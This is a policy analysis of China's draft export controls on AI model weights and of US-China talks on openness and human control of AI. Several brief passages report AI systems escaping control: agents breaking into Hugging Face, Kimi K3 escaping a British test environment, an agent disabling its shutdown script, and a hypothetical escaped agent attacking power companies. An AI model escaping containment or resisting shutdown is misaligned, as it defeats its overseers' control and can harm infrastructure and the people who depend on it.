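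Reports differ on whether these thresholds apply only to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. According to The Straits Times, a restricted model would need to be trained on important data and have either two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. An Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, treats either size or world-leading ability as sufficient, as does ChinaTalk.

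The second reading is almost certainly right. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a firm that analysed the annex in Chinese, describes important data and the thresholds as separate control points. The draft exempts models if important data make up no more than 0.1% of their training data and the developer meets certain safety conditions. The firm points out that this exemption applies only to the important-data control, so a model that qualifies can still be restricted as core technology. A company that trained a sufficiently large model on public web pages would therefore still need a licence, whereas under the Straits Times' reading it could avoid the thresholds altogether.

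### How the draft treats openness

Two provisions protect open models. The controls exclude AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or an academic paper. Akin reads this exclusion as covering every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. For restricted technology that is not yet public, the Ministry of Commerce promises "automatic licences and other facilitation measures" if the company releases it as open source.

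The ministry describes the result as *jibao jichu* (即报即出), roughly "export as soon as you report". The controls therefore apply only when a new model is first released, because there is nothing left to license once the weights are public.

The table shows what a Chinese company could do with a restricted model once the catalogue was final, if the ministry kept its proposals.

| What the company does | Is it a controlled export? | What it needs |
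|---|---|---|
| Answers foreign users through an API, app or website | No | No technology export licence |
| Offers a lightweight version on users' devices | No | No technology export licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Yes | Automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Yes | Ordinary licence, unless an exception applies |
| Publishes new weights as open source | Yes | Automatic licence |
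| Shares weights that are already public | No | No technology export licence |

The treatment of servers is fairly consistent. If a foreigner uses an API for a model running in China, no technology leaves the country. If the company moves the model to a data centre in Singapore, it has exported the technology, even though nobody else can download it. The ministry is willing to make this kind of export easy because it considers the risks of running a model on a company's own cloud "relatively controllable".

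This favours Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, over start-ups such as Zhipu that rely on other companies' servers. A start-up that wanted to serve an unpublished model from a rented American cloud might need an ordinary licence. If it published the weights, the cloud company could simply download them. The draft might therefore give small labs another reason to keep publishing their weights.

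The proposal would treat open-source releases as leniently as a company's own cloud, although the risks can hardly be controlled in the same way. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to give a new model to a single bank in Malaysia, even though it would know the customer, could restrict the use by contract and could ask about the bank's security. If it put the same weights online for anyone to download, including criminals, it would qualify for an automatic licence.

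The ministry's reason is to support an open-source ecosystem, which is understandable as economic policy but makes little sense as a safety measure. The inconsistency also creates a loophole, since a company that expected trouble over a private deal could publish the model instead. A possible defence is that private customers often get more than weights, such as training code and help from engineers. Even so, officials probably won't leave this gap entirely open in the final text.

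The ministry has not defined "open source" for the proposed controls, so a strict official could insist on the narrower meaning, which requires training code and data. That would exclude nearly every leading Chinese model from the promised measures. Officials could also attach conditions to automatic licences. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the promised measures as exemptions already in force.

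The ministry offers "more convenience and support" for exports between WAICO members for capacity building, shared technology or joint rule-making. It does not explain how this would improve on an automatic licence. The promise adds little for open weights, because member countries can download the same weights as everyone else.

### What kind of control a licence secures

The ministry's spokesperson said the controls would "ensure that AI remains under human control", in The Straits Times' translation. The phrase is close to Xi's wording in July, but the spokesperson used it after describing people who might use AI to write malicious code and attack sensitive systems, so the concern here is mainly that the wrong people could control AI.

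The ministry also speaks of preventing technology from "getting out of control and spreading improperly", pairing loss of control (*shikong*) with the spread of technology to other people. Export controls can help limit that spread, but they can do very little about an agent that disables its shutdown script, wherever it runs.

A licence therefore mostly lets the state supervise transfers. Officials learn about a transfer before it happens and, under an ordinary licence, can refuse it. The exemptions for APIs and the easier terms for company-owned clouds also encourage developers to keep control over how others use their models. None of these rules gives users a way to shut a model down, and the published proposals don't require developers to prove that a model stops when told to.

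The automatic licence, the weakest in the draft, may not let the state block open-source releases, but it would give officials notice of them. Officials could then contact a lab before it uploads a model, when influencing the release is much easier. The licence could therefore still affect what companies publish, though outsiders would have trouble seeing that effect.

The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the ministries distinguish underlying capabilities, such as weights, from the products and services built on them. A company that sells only a model's answers keeps its technology in China. This is a familiar way to protect intellectual property, which suggests another motive for the controls. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi linked intellectual property directly to national security, so Chinese officials may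 see no need to choose between protecting one and protecting the other.

### Kimi K3 under the draft

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-source model in the world when Moonshot launched it, according to Science and Technology Daily. It is well over the parameter threshold, so its weights would have been restricted if the catalogue had already included the new entries. But the weights have been public since July, so the proposed controls would not apply to them, and a Chinese cloud company could still send a copy abroad.

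Moonshot's private training code and unpublished methods could still count as core technology. A new version of K3 that a Chinese company had trained further for one foreign customer probably could too, because it would have as many parameters as the original and its weights would not be public. That company would then need a licence, even if it were much smaller than Moonshot, which would have avoided the rules by publishing K3's weights.

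If the rules had been in force in July, Moonshot would have had to apply for a licence before uploading K3's weights. The 11 days between K3's launch and the upload should have been enough if officials granted licences on receipt, but a security review of the kind Chen Bing proposed might well have taken longer.

### A smaller open model

Suppose a Chinese university wants to publish a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this model would take 1.8×10^24 operations. That is less than 2% of the compute threshold, and the model has only 1.5% of the parameters needed to qualify by size. In most cases the university could publish it without a licence.

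The model could still be restricted despite its size if it ranked among the world's top ten for training efficiency. A model that translates Tibetan might also be restricted under an entry on Chinese and ethnic minority languages if it performed well enough, even though few people would consider it frontier AI.

Training data could also be a problem if, for example, the university had added geological records that officials classified as important data. The 0.1% exception would allow up to 10 billion tokens of such data in this example, if officials counted by tokens. The university would also have to show that the data did not substantially improve core research capabilities in the field, that it had taken security precautions, and that the model did not reproduce the records. Data that anyone can lawfully obtain would be exempt.

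These conditions are fairly sensible, but documenting them could be expensive for a small team. A large company has lawyers who can settle whether a model ranks ninth or eleventh in its category. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export, which is probably true for small models. However, Shivam expects Indian businesses that depend on Chinese models to face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use.

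### A prohibited attack tool

The clearest case is probably a program that uses AI to write malicious code, change it to avoid detection and attack a power grid. If it met the thresholds, no company could export it, since the promise of automatic licences covers only restricted technology. The ministry's assurance about APIs also refers to restricted models, so a company could not safely assume it could sell the program as an online service.

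But a tool that is already public would be exempt, if Akin is right that the public-domain provision covers prohibited entries. This exemption is realistic, because a ban on exporting a program after publication would achieve little. The ARTEX hacking program, for example, kept circulating after its developer took it offline. With the exemption, the prohibition would work only for tools whose owners have kept them private and are willing to obey the law.

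The gap is larger for tools that both attackers and defenders can use. AI that finds security flaws is restricted rather than prohibited, because defenders use it too. Under the ministry's promise as worded, a company that released such technology as open source could qualify for an automatic licence. The spokesperson justified the controls by citing the danger of cyberattacks, yet one of the technologies most closely tied to that danger might go through the fastest licensing channel. If officials intend to check these releases more carefully, they will need to say so in the final rules.

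A Chinese hacker who uses the tool within China would not be exporting anything, so the attack would fall under criminal law rather than the export-control catalogue.

### What companies did after the draft

DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered under the interim scheme. They clearly did so because of the announcement, since the duty to register did not exist before 16 October. It is less clear what this implies about their models. Neither company made any of the four models that ChinaTalk counted as having over two trillion parameters. They may have registered because of a top-ten ranking, an agent technology or caution.

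Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that Chinese companies were reducing the hacking abilities of new models after the draft appeared. The controls are a plausible reason, since a model that scores below the benchmarks in the entry for finding flaws would avoid that entry. But a lab might well have become more careful without any threat of export controls, because of other events around the same time. Hackers were using DeepSeek with ARTEX, TC260 had warned about AI-directed cyberattacks in September, and CrowdStrike published its report on VAPOR PANDA at the end of October.

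Alibaba's decision not to publish the weights of its newest flagship model is the weakest evidence that the draft controls are having an effect. Alibaba had already kept some of its best models closed for commercial reasons before the draft existed. The draft also gives companies an incentive to publish weights quickly. ChinaTalk notes that a lab can rush out a large model before the rules are final, so that its weights are already public when the controls begin.

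Uncertainty could still have influenced Alibaba. A company that has just discussed limits with the ministry might wait rather than annoy its regulator with a hurried release. No direct evidence supports this, and the commercial explanation is sufficient.

DeepSeek's December release policy is similarly hard to attribute to the draft. It covers several dangers that the draft barely mentions, such as manipulation and loss of human control, so it cannot be only an attempt to comply, though the draft may have affected its timing.

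### A ban, a lever or a survey?

The published proposals do not support some coverage's claim that the draft is the beginning of the end for Chinese open models. They promise open-weight releases automatic licences and exempt everything already online, which a government that wanted a ban would not do. The worry is more plausible for the future, because once advanced weights are on the restricted list, officials could withdraw the automatic licence without passing a new statute. Companies would then have to seek permission that could be refused.

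Others see the proposed controls as a bargaining tool. A commentary in HK01, a Hong Kong news site, argues that China has moved from fearing foreign restrictions to holding "cards" of its own. ChinaTalk likewise describes the catalogue in recent years as a list of technologies China can use to put pressure on others. There was a precedent in 2020. Donald Trump's first administration was threatening TikTok with a ban if the app did not go to an American buyer, and China then put algorithms in the catalogue. The ministry denies that the new revision targets any country and calls it routine, but Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance".

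The bargaining theory works well for solar technology, where China can refuse to share production methods that few others have, but poorly for open weights, because China cannot take back a model that Americans have already downloaded. China could threaten to withhold the next model, but it would then lose the foreign users and goodwill that its open-source policy is meant to win.

ChinaTalk also suggests that officials are collecting information before they decide what to license. It found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration. The ministry lists "understanding the demand for technology exports" as one purpose of the requirement, along with preventing risks. This is the best-supported explanation for registration, and it would fit Webster's view that the government has not decided what to do about open weights. It explains the outright prohibitions less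 well, since officials do not need to collect more information to know that they oppose exporting attack tools.

Registration data could still mislead officials. Companies that think their models fall just outside the thresholds will not register, and those that register everything to be safe will make exports look more sensitive than they are. Officials may also learn more about contracts with named customers than about free downloads.

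### Since comments closed on 15 November

As of Akin's 20 November summary, registration was in effect, but the list of controlled technologies and the activities that exporters must register were still unsettled. No final catalogue had been issued, which was unsurprising so soon after the deadline.

Earlier revisions took much longer. The ministry issued its previous draft on 2 January 2025, according to Xinhua's *China solicits public opinion on adjustment of tech export ban catalog* (2025), and the final version on 15 July, more than six months later. The revision before that took about a year, from the end of 2022 to December 2023. If the new revision takes a similar amount of time, the final catalogue would appear between about May and October 2027. It could take longer because the draft has forty additions in three industries, while the 2025 revision made only five changes. However,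 officials may want to hurry because AI models become outdated quickly.

Industry comments can change the proposed controls. Han Kun found that in 2023 the ministry narrowed or clarified several proposed entries on new technologies after hearing from industry, and the whole catalogue shrank from 164 entries to 134. AI companies therefore have good reason to argue over the top-ten rule and the definition of open source.

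## How do openness and human control figure in international AI negotiations?

China and the United States both say that people should stay in control of AI, but they disagree about openness. China offers open models to developing countries as a shared resource, while American politicians have discussed banning or labelling them. The two governments' joint announcements on AI cover risks and incidents but not published weights. Their most practical result so far is a planned channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

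### What China proposes

For the past two years, Chinese leaders have told other countries that AI needs both wider access and stronger safeguards. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected danger. He compared safety to the brakes on a car, which let the driver accelerate with confidence, and warned against AI becoming a "game for the rich". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that senior officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that government action tended to follow when they did so in finance.

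The next month, China signed the final statement of the Paris AI summit along with more than 60 others, while the United States and Britain declined. Signing required little of China, because the statement mainly promoted AI development and the summit produced no concrete safety protocols.

The World AI Conference in Shanghai adopted China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. People's Daily describes safety and controllability as core principles of the plan. The plan also promises to help developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI", according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). China Daily reported that Premier Li Qiang told the conference China would work with other countries on software and hardware and do more to promote open source. The plan's principles are aims, since a conference cannot impose legal duties on governments.

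China also says the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI. All UN members held their first dedicated meeting on the subject in Geneva in July 2026. Among the more than 1,500 submissions, most of those from non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity, according to Graylin and colleagues. China's emphasis on access therefore suits an audience of governments.

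Chinese officials have been less specific about what they would do themselves. In June 2026, China Daily quoted an official as saying that China had "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models". In October, the Ministry of Commerce proposed restricting exports of advanced model weights. Sun Xiaobo came closest to a commitment in August, when he told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on a domestic AI law.

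### WAICO and its offer

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's most ambitious proposal because it creates a permanent institution. Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

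Some later sources list more members. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by mid-August People's Daily counted 38 founding members. A Chinese official privately told Chatham House that Beijing plans to vastly expand the membership.

The agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with a broad mandate to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in what China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) calls a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". The article's summary of the agreement mentions neither open source nor human control.

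The programme China announced alongside WAICO covers eight areas, including shared open-source ecosystems and the coordination of rules and standards. China also presented an open-source language model called Fenghe. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union.

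China has committed to provide training places, and other governments can check whether it does. Its proposal to share open-source ecosystems is only an aim, because it doesn't oblige Alibaba or Moonshot to publish their next models. The table shows which of China's other proposals are checkable commitments and which are aims.

| Proposal | Openness | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Aim: wider access for developing countries | Aim: "controllability" as a core principle |
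| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Not in the reported mandate | Not in the reported mandate, though safe development is an aim |
| Programme announced with WAICO | Aim: shared open-source ecosystems | Aim: laws, monitoring and emergency response |
| Foreign Ministry statements, September 2026 | Slogan: "open and inclusive development" | Aim: stronger safeguards against loss of control |

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier. In both cases, China offered developing countries a resource before the United States had proposed an alternative. The bank offers loans, which it must approve project by project. WAICO's main resource is access to models, which many countries were already using before the organisation existed.

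Open weights make China's offer easy to accept but give China less leverage than a lender has. A government can download Qwen without joining WAICO, and China cannot take back the copy if that government later votes against China. So WAICO has to attract members by offering training, computing power and a say over standards.

Observers disagree about whether WAICO competes with the UN. Some think China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding. Others think WAICO's work overlaps so much with the UN secretary-general's proposed fund for skills, data and computing power that the two could be combined. Alvin Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference, thinks the first group is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO would do. He recommends that Western countries take part as observers and help write WAICO's evaluation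 standards. This seems sensible, because a boycott would leave those standards to China.

### Are open models a public good?

China tells developing countries that open models are a public good. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can be stopped from using it. Published weights fit this definition unusually well. If Togo's government downloads a model to translate official forms, Brunei's can download the same one, and neither then needs permission from Beijing or Washington to use it.

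To run an open-weight model, a country also needs servers, electricity and engineers. Unlike the weights, these cost money, and a server that Togo is using is not available to Brunei. A free model may do little for a ministry that cannot afford to run it. But Chinese models tend to be cheap to operate, and Chatham House considers Kimi K3's combination of low cost, open weights and high performance an attractive offer.

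People's Daily borrows a comparison from a New York Times commentary, in which advanced AI can resemble either nuclear weapons, which need strict control, or nuclear energy, which countries can share because the risks are manageable. The newspaper prefers the comparison to nuclear energy, but this is awkward for open weights. International inspectors monitor civil nuclear plants and suppliers can withhold fuel, whereas nobody inspects private copies of an open model, and those copies need nothing further from the developer.

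Zhang Huibin, the legal scholar who wrote of "using technology to carry rules", is unusually frank about what China might gain. He calls open-weight models a "digital public good" whose users will "naturally accept" the rules that come with them, and considers this approach "more sustainable and more persuasive than exporting rules on their own" (translated by Cheung and Wang). He supports the method, but critics of Chinese AI diplomacy could quote the same passage as evidence that the models come with conditions.

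Suppose Senegal's health ministry builds an advice service on a Chinese model. Its engineers learn the tools that Chinese developers use and test the service with the Chinese questions and thresholds that are easiest to obtain. When the ministry buys its next system, it asks suppliers to pass the same tests. A European company then has to meet Chinese standards to compete, although China never asked Senegal to adopt them.

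Each step is plausible but not automatic, since the ministry could test the same model against European standards. WAICO's programme includes training courses and technical standards, which are likely to spread more rules than the weights do.

Chatham House raises the sharper concern that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the CAC. This describes Chinese practice better than it describes Xi's wording, which referred to control by humankind. Party control also would not transfer directly to other countries. If Senegal copied the Chinese system of filing and content tests, Senegalese officials would decide what a chatbot may say. That might appeal to some governments and give their citizens good reason to worry.

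Companies have their own interests in offering AI as a public good. Lab executives and other contacts told Graylin that Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, so a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. He also reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that other companies hoping to expand abroad often resist state investment because it can put off foreign customers. State ownership may also make a company's free models seem less generous.

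The most serious dependence is on future models, because a country like Senegal can keep the copy it has but cannot make a Chinese lab publish the next version. Chatham House warned in August that limits on foreign downloads would make Chinese models less appealing. The automatic licences in the October draft should reassure foreign users for now, but Beijing could change the terms.

### American policy on model weights

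American policy has dealt with two problems, American weights going abroad and Chinese weights coming in. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 addressed only American weights going abroad, and it covered closed weights but not published ones. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, and in August 2026 Cheung and Wang found that nothing had replaced it.

Neither China's October draft nor the American diffusion rule restricts weights once they are public. But an American company could have avoided the diffusion rule by publishing its model, while a Chinese company would need an automatic licence to publish one above the thresholds. On paper, at least, China's proposal gives the government more say over open releases than the American rule did.

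Zhang and his co-author Xu Lei saw an opportunity in the American exemption. They argue that uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publication under American law, so Chinese models can spread worldwide and will be hard for American regulators to block. They are right about export controls, but Congress could still restrict what Americans do with a Chinese model, even if it could not stop people in Brazil from downloading it.

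By July 2026, politicians in Washington were discussing proposals to ban open-weight models from particular countries and to require labels showing where a model came from. According to Cheung and Wang, neither proposal had given the government a legal means of controlling weights by mid-August. It is unclear how the proposals have progressed since then.

Both would require lawmakers to decide whether a model derived from a Chinese one is also Chinese. For example, an American hospital might use a model that a Texas company retrained from Qwen. If lawmakers counted every derivative, the rule would cover more than 100,000 models based on Qwen alone, including some whose makers never recorded which model they started from. If they counted only unaltered models, a company could avoid the rule with a little extra training.

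A label is easier to defend than a ban because it gives the hospital information and lets it choose. A ban would work reasonably well against cloud companies and government contractors, whom officials can find and inspect, but badly against someone running a private copy. It would also do nothing about hackers abroad, who are a large part of why Americans worry about these models.

The Trump administration has so far acted mainly on chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Such measures might slow the training of the next Kimi model but do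 not affect copies of the current one.

Chinese labs argue that chip controls make AI less safe. Several of Graylin's contacts said that a developer short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on testing. The labs want more chips, so their argument calls for some caution, but it is believable because safety tests use the same scarce hardware as training and earn no money.

Some American companies also favour open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for lower barriers to open-source AI so that Americans can compete with Chinese models, and Nvidia has released an open model family. An agreement to limit open weights would therefore have opponents in both countries.

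### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all called for more moderate development of frontier AI. According to ETV Bharat, Altman said that progress "should be slower" and that competition did not justify recklessness. They worried that AI could become too powerful before anyone knew how to control it. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic also wanted independent monitors inside AI companies.

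Chinese state media treated the appeal as an attempt to hold China back. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and likened the proposed coordination to a club that writes its rules before inviting anyone. A Global Times editorial accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook". According to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, the editorial also said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so it accepted that the risk exists.

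The Foreign Ministry took a milder position, especially after the first day. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The next day he cited TC260's new framework and said that faster progress made safeguards more important and that no single country or company could solve the problem alone. He thus accepted much of the argument for a slowdown, though he did not endorse one.

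US President Donald Trump also rejected the appeal. He compared the warnings to a "global warming scam" and claimed that China would benefit from efforts to restrict AI. The Chinese state press likewise opposed a slowdown, on the grounds that it would help the United States.

A slowdown could favor either country, depending on who takes part. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese labs could catch up, as Trump fears. If everyone stopped at their current level, Chinese companies would remain several months behind, which is close to China Daily's complaint. Chip controls make a general pause look worse to Beijing because they would continue to limit China after the pause ended. A proposal that asked both sides to slow down but left those controls in place would therefore probably fail, even if the people making it were sincere about the danger.

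The charge of coordination is less convincing as an explanation of the companies' motives. The three companies compete fiercely, and a slowdown would cost them money, though they might still prefer one whose terms they helped to write. China Daily has a stronger argument that a global safety framework has to include China, since Chinese labs could otherwise train and publish the models that American companies had agreed to delay.

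Open weights would make a joint slowdown easier to check in some ways and harder in others. Once a lab publishes a model, foreign institutes can test it without anyone's permission, so they would soon notice a large jump in ability, though too late to stop the model from spreading. They would learn nothing about models the lab had kept private. Checking those would require something like the monitors Anthropic proposed. China has not suggested such monitors and relies on standards, security assessments and outside testing.

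During the same dispute, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned about American models, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both are closed, so his argument is about the power of closed systems. Keeping them private may stop criminals from copying them, but it doesn't reassure a Chinese official who thinks the American government could use them.

China has some experience of pacing AI. In 2023 its companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished the rules on generative AI, then released several major products soon after the rules took effect. The delay affected services offered to the public rather than research, and the government imposed it for its own reasons. It shows that Beijing can hold back a product when it wants to, but is little evidence that Beijing would do so if foreigners asked.

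### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The first agreement between the United States and China on human control covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. Open weights hardly affect this promise, because each government decides how its own forces launch a missile, whichever model they use. The promise was easy to make because neither side had to restrict a company or give up a technology, but neither has a simple way to verify that the other is keeping it.

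The two governments had also discussed a wider range of AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they opened a new dialogue within their trade consultations. China's Ministry of Commerce announced on 24 September that the first session had taken place, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. Both negotiate tariffs, whereas the Foreign Ministry's arms control department usually coordinates China's AI diplomacy. Trade officials can deal with chips and AI safety together, but a dispute over goods such as soybeans could also interrupt talks about runaway AI agents.

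Xi's state visit to Washington ended the next day without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. The two governments did announce a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. However, the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council calls it AI and promises the exchange "in November".

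Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence." Researchers normally use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than humans, so a literal reader might think the channel applies only to such a system. In a reply published by the Party journal Qiushi, China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording and suggested that both sides keep discussing it. The ministry avoided an argument, but the two sides will eventually need a shared list of what counts as an incident.

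Bessent described the plans for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release is the part most relevant to open weights, since a lab cannot withdraw a model after publishing it.

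The next session was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place or what it covered.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the conversation differently. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. Trump told NBC that both sides favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

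Bessent gave the most specific account the following day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The missing text matters because Bessent described the agreement in three ways within one interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of AI not acting autonomously in "major military actions", and later of no "major military operation" starting without a human. If a general ordered an attack and hundreds of drones then chose their own targets, the last version would permit it because a human started the operation, but the first would not.

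Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to act faster than its opponents. He said that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. An officer with four seconds to approve a strike takes part in the decision but may not control it. The two governments would need to specify how much time and information the officer must have, and neither is likely to welcome inspectors.

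Trump's position also limits how far the talks can go. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that Washington opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, though he added that "we have to be careful". An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods fit this position because neither requires new rules for American companies, but a joint limit on releasing models would conflict with it.

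### Loss of control or misuse?

After visiting Shanghai, Graylin expected proposals about loss of control over AI to fail because Chinese regulators and labs gave the issue little priority. He thought the two countries could cooperate more easily against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, even though he found that Chinese officials paid little attention to the risk of such weapons.

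China Economic Net's commentary on the new dialogue, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展*, emphasised preventing malicious misuse and listed the handling of sudden incidents among possible subjects for talks. It also said that AI should remain under human control and serve people. Brian Tse of Concordia AI believes Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ mainly in how they describe and rank them.

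Cyberattacks are a poor starting point for talks, though, because each government suspects the other of carrying them out. The hackers who used DeepSeek against foreign ministries in the autumn had links to China, according to CrowdStrike, and Chen's warning shows a similar suspicion of American models. A promise to fight misuse would soon raise the question of whether it covers hacking by the governments themselves. It would also bring open weights into the talks. American negotiators might ask China to stop publishing models that are good at hacking, and Chinese negotiators could reply that the strongest such models are American.

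Biological and chemical weapons are a more promising topic for negotiation. Neither government benefits if a terrorist group learns to make a pathogen, and developers in both countries can keep the most dangerous data out of training without giving up open release. The two sides could compare which data they exclude and how they test whether their models lack that knowledge. They would need to be careful, since a detailed list of what to remove would also help someone looking for it.

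Loss of control has become a better subject for negotiation since July. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment a few weeks later, so neither country can present the problem as the other's alone. An escape is also easier to admit to than an attack because it involves no hostile intent. Xi and the Foreign Ministry have both spoken of loss of control since Graylin's visit, so his forecast now looks somewhat too pessimistic about general statements. It may still be right about binding measures, because neither side has proposed any.

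An incident channel can serve both purposes, since a government under attack often needs to know first whether anyone ordered it. If an agent running on a Chinese company's servers started breaking into American power companies, Washington might mistake it for a state attack. A call from Beijing explaining that the agent had escaped and that the company was shutting it down could prevent retaliation.

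The call would be less useful if the agent used an open-weight model that someone in a third country had downloaded. Beijing could not identify the operator or order the lab to stop the copy, and neither government could switch the agent off itself. Moonshot or DeepSeek could still explain how the model behaves and which instructions tend to stop it, and the two governments could ask the third country for help.

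At a session on AI cooperation at the Shanghai conference, a modest first step was suggested, based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet warships had repeatedly come dangerously close to one another, so the two navies agreed on signals and procedures, though they remained rivals. The equivalent for AI would be a common list of incident types, a standard report form, and thresholds for urgency. Several of Graylin's contacts also supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

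Such arrangements could give both governments better evidence in their argument over open weights without requiring them to agree. If both used the same test for hacking ability or resistance to shutdown, an American official could compare a new Qwen model with a new Claude model before either was released, and a Chinese official would have a harder time dismissing a bad result as propaganda.

Distrust remains the main obstacle. People at the conference told Graylin that they doubted the United States would honour an agreement, and that they most wanted Washington to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Sceptics reply that this would require little of Beijing and give Chinese companies real capabilities. Graylin agrees about Beijing's motives but still supports a limited trial, in which Washington would remove a few companies conditionally and could put them back on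 the lists. He judges an arrangement by whether it lets each side check something it cannot check today.
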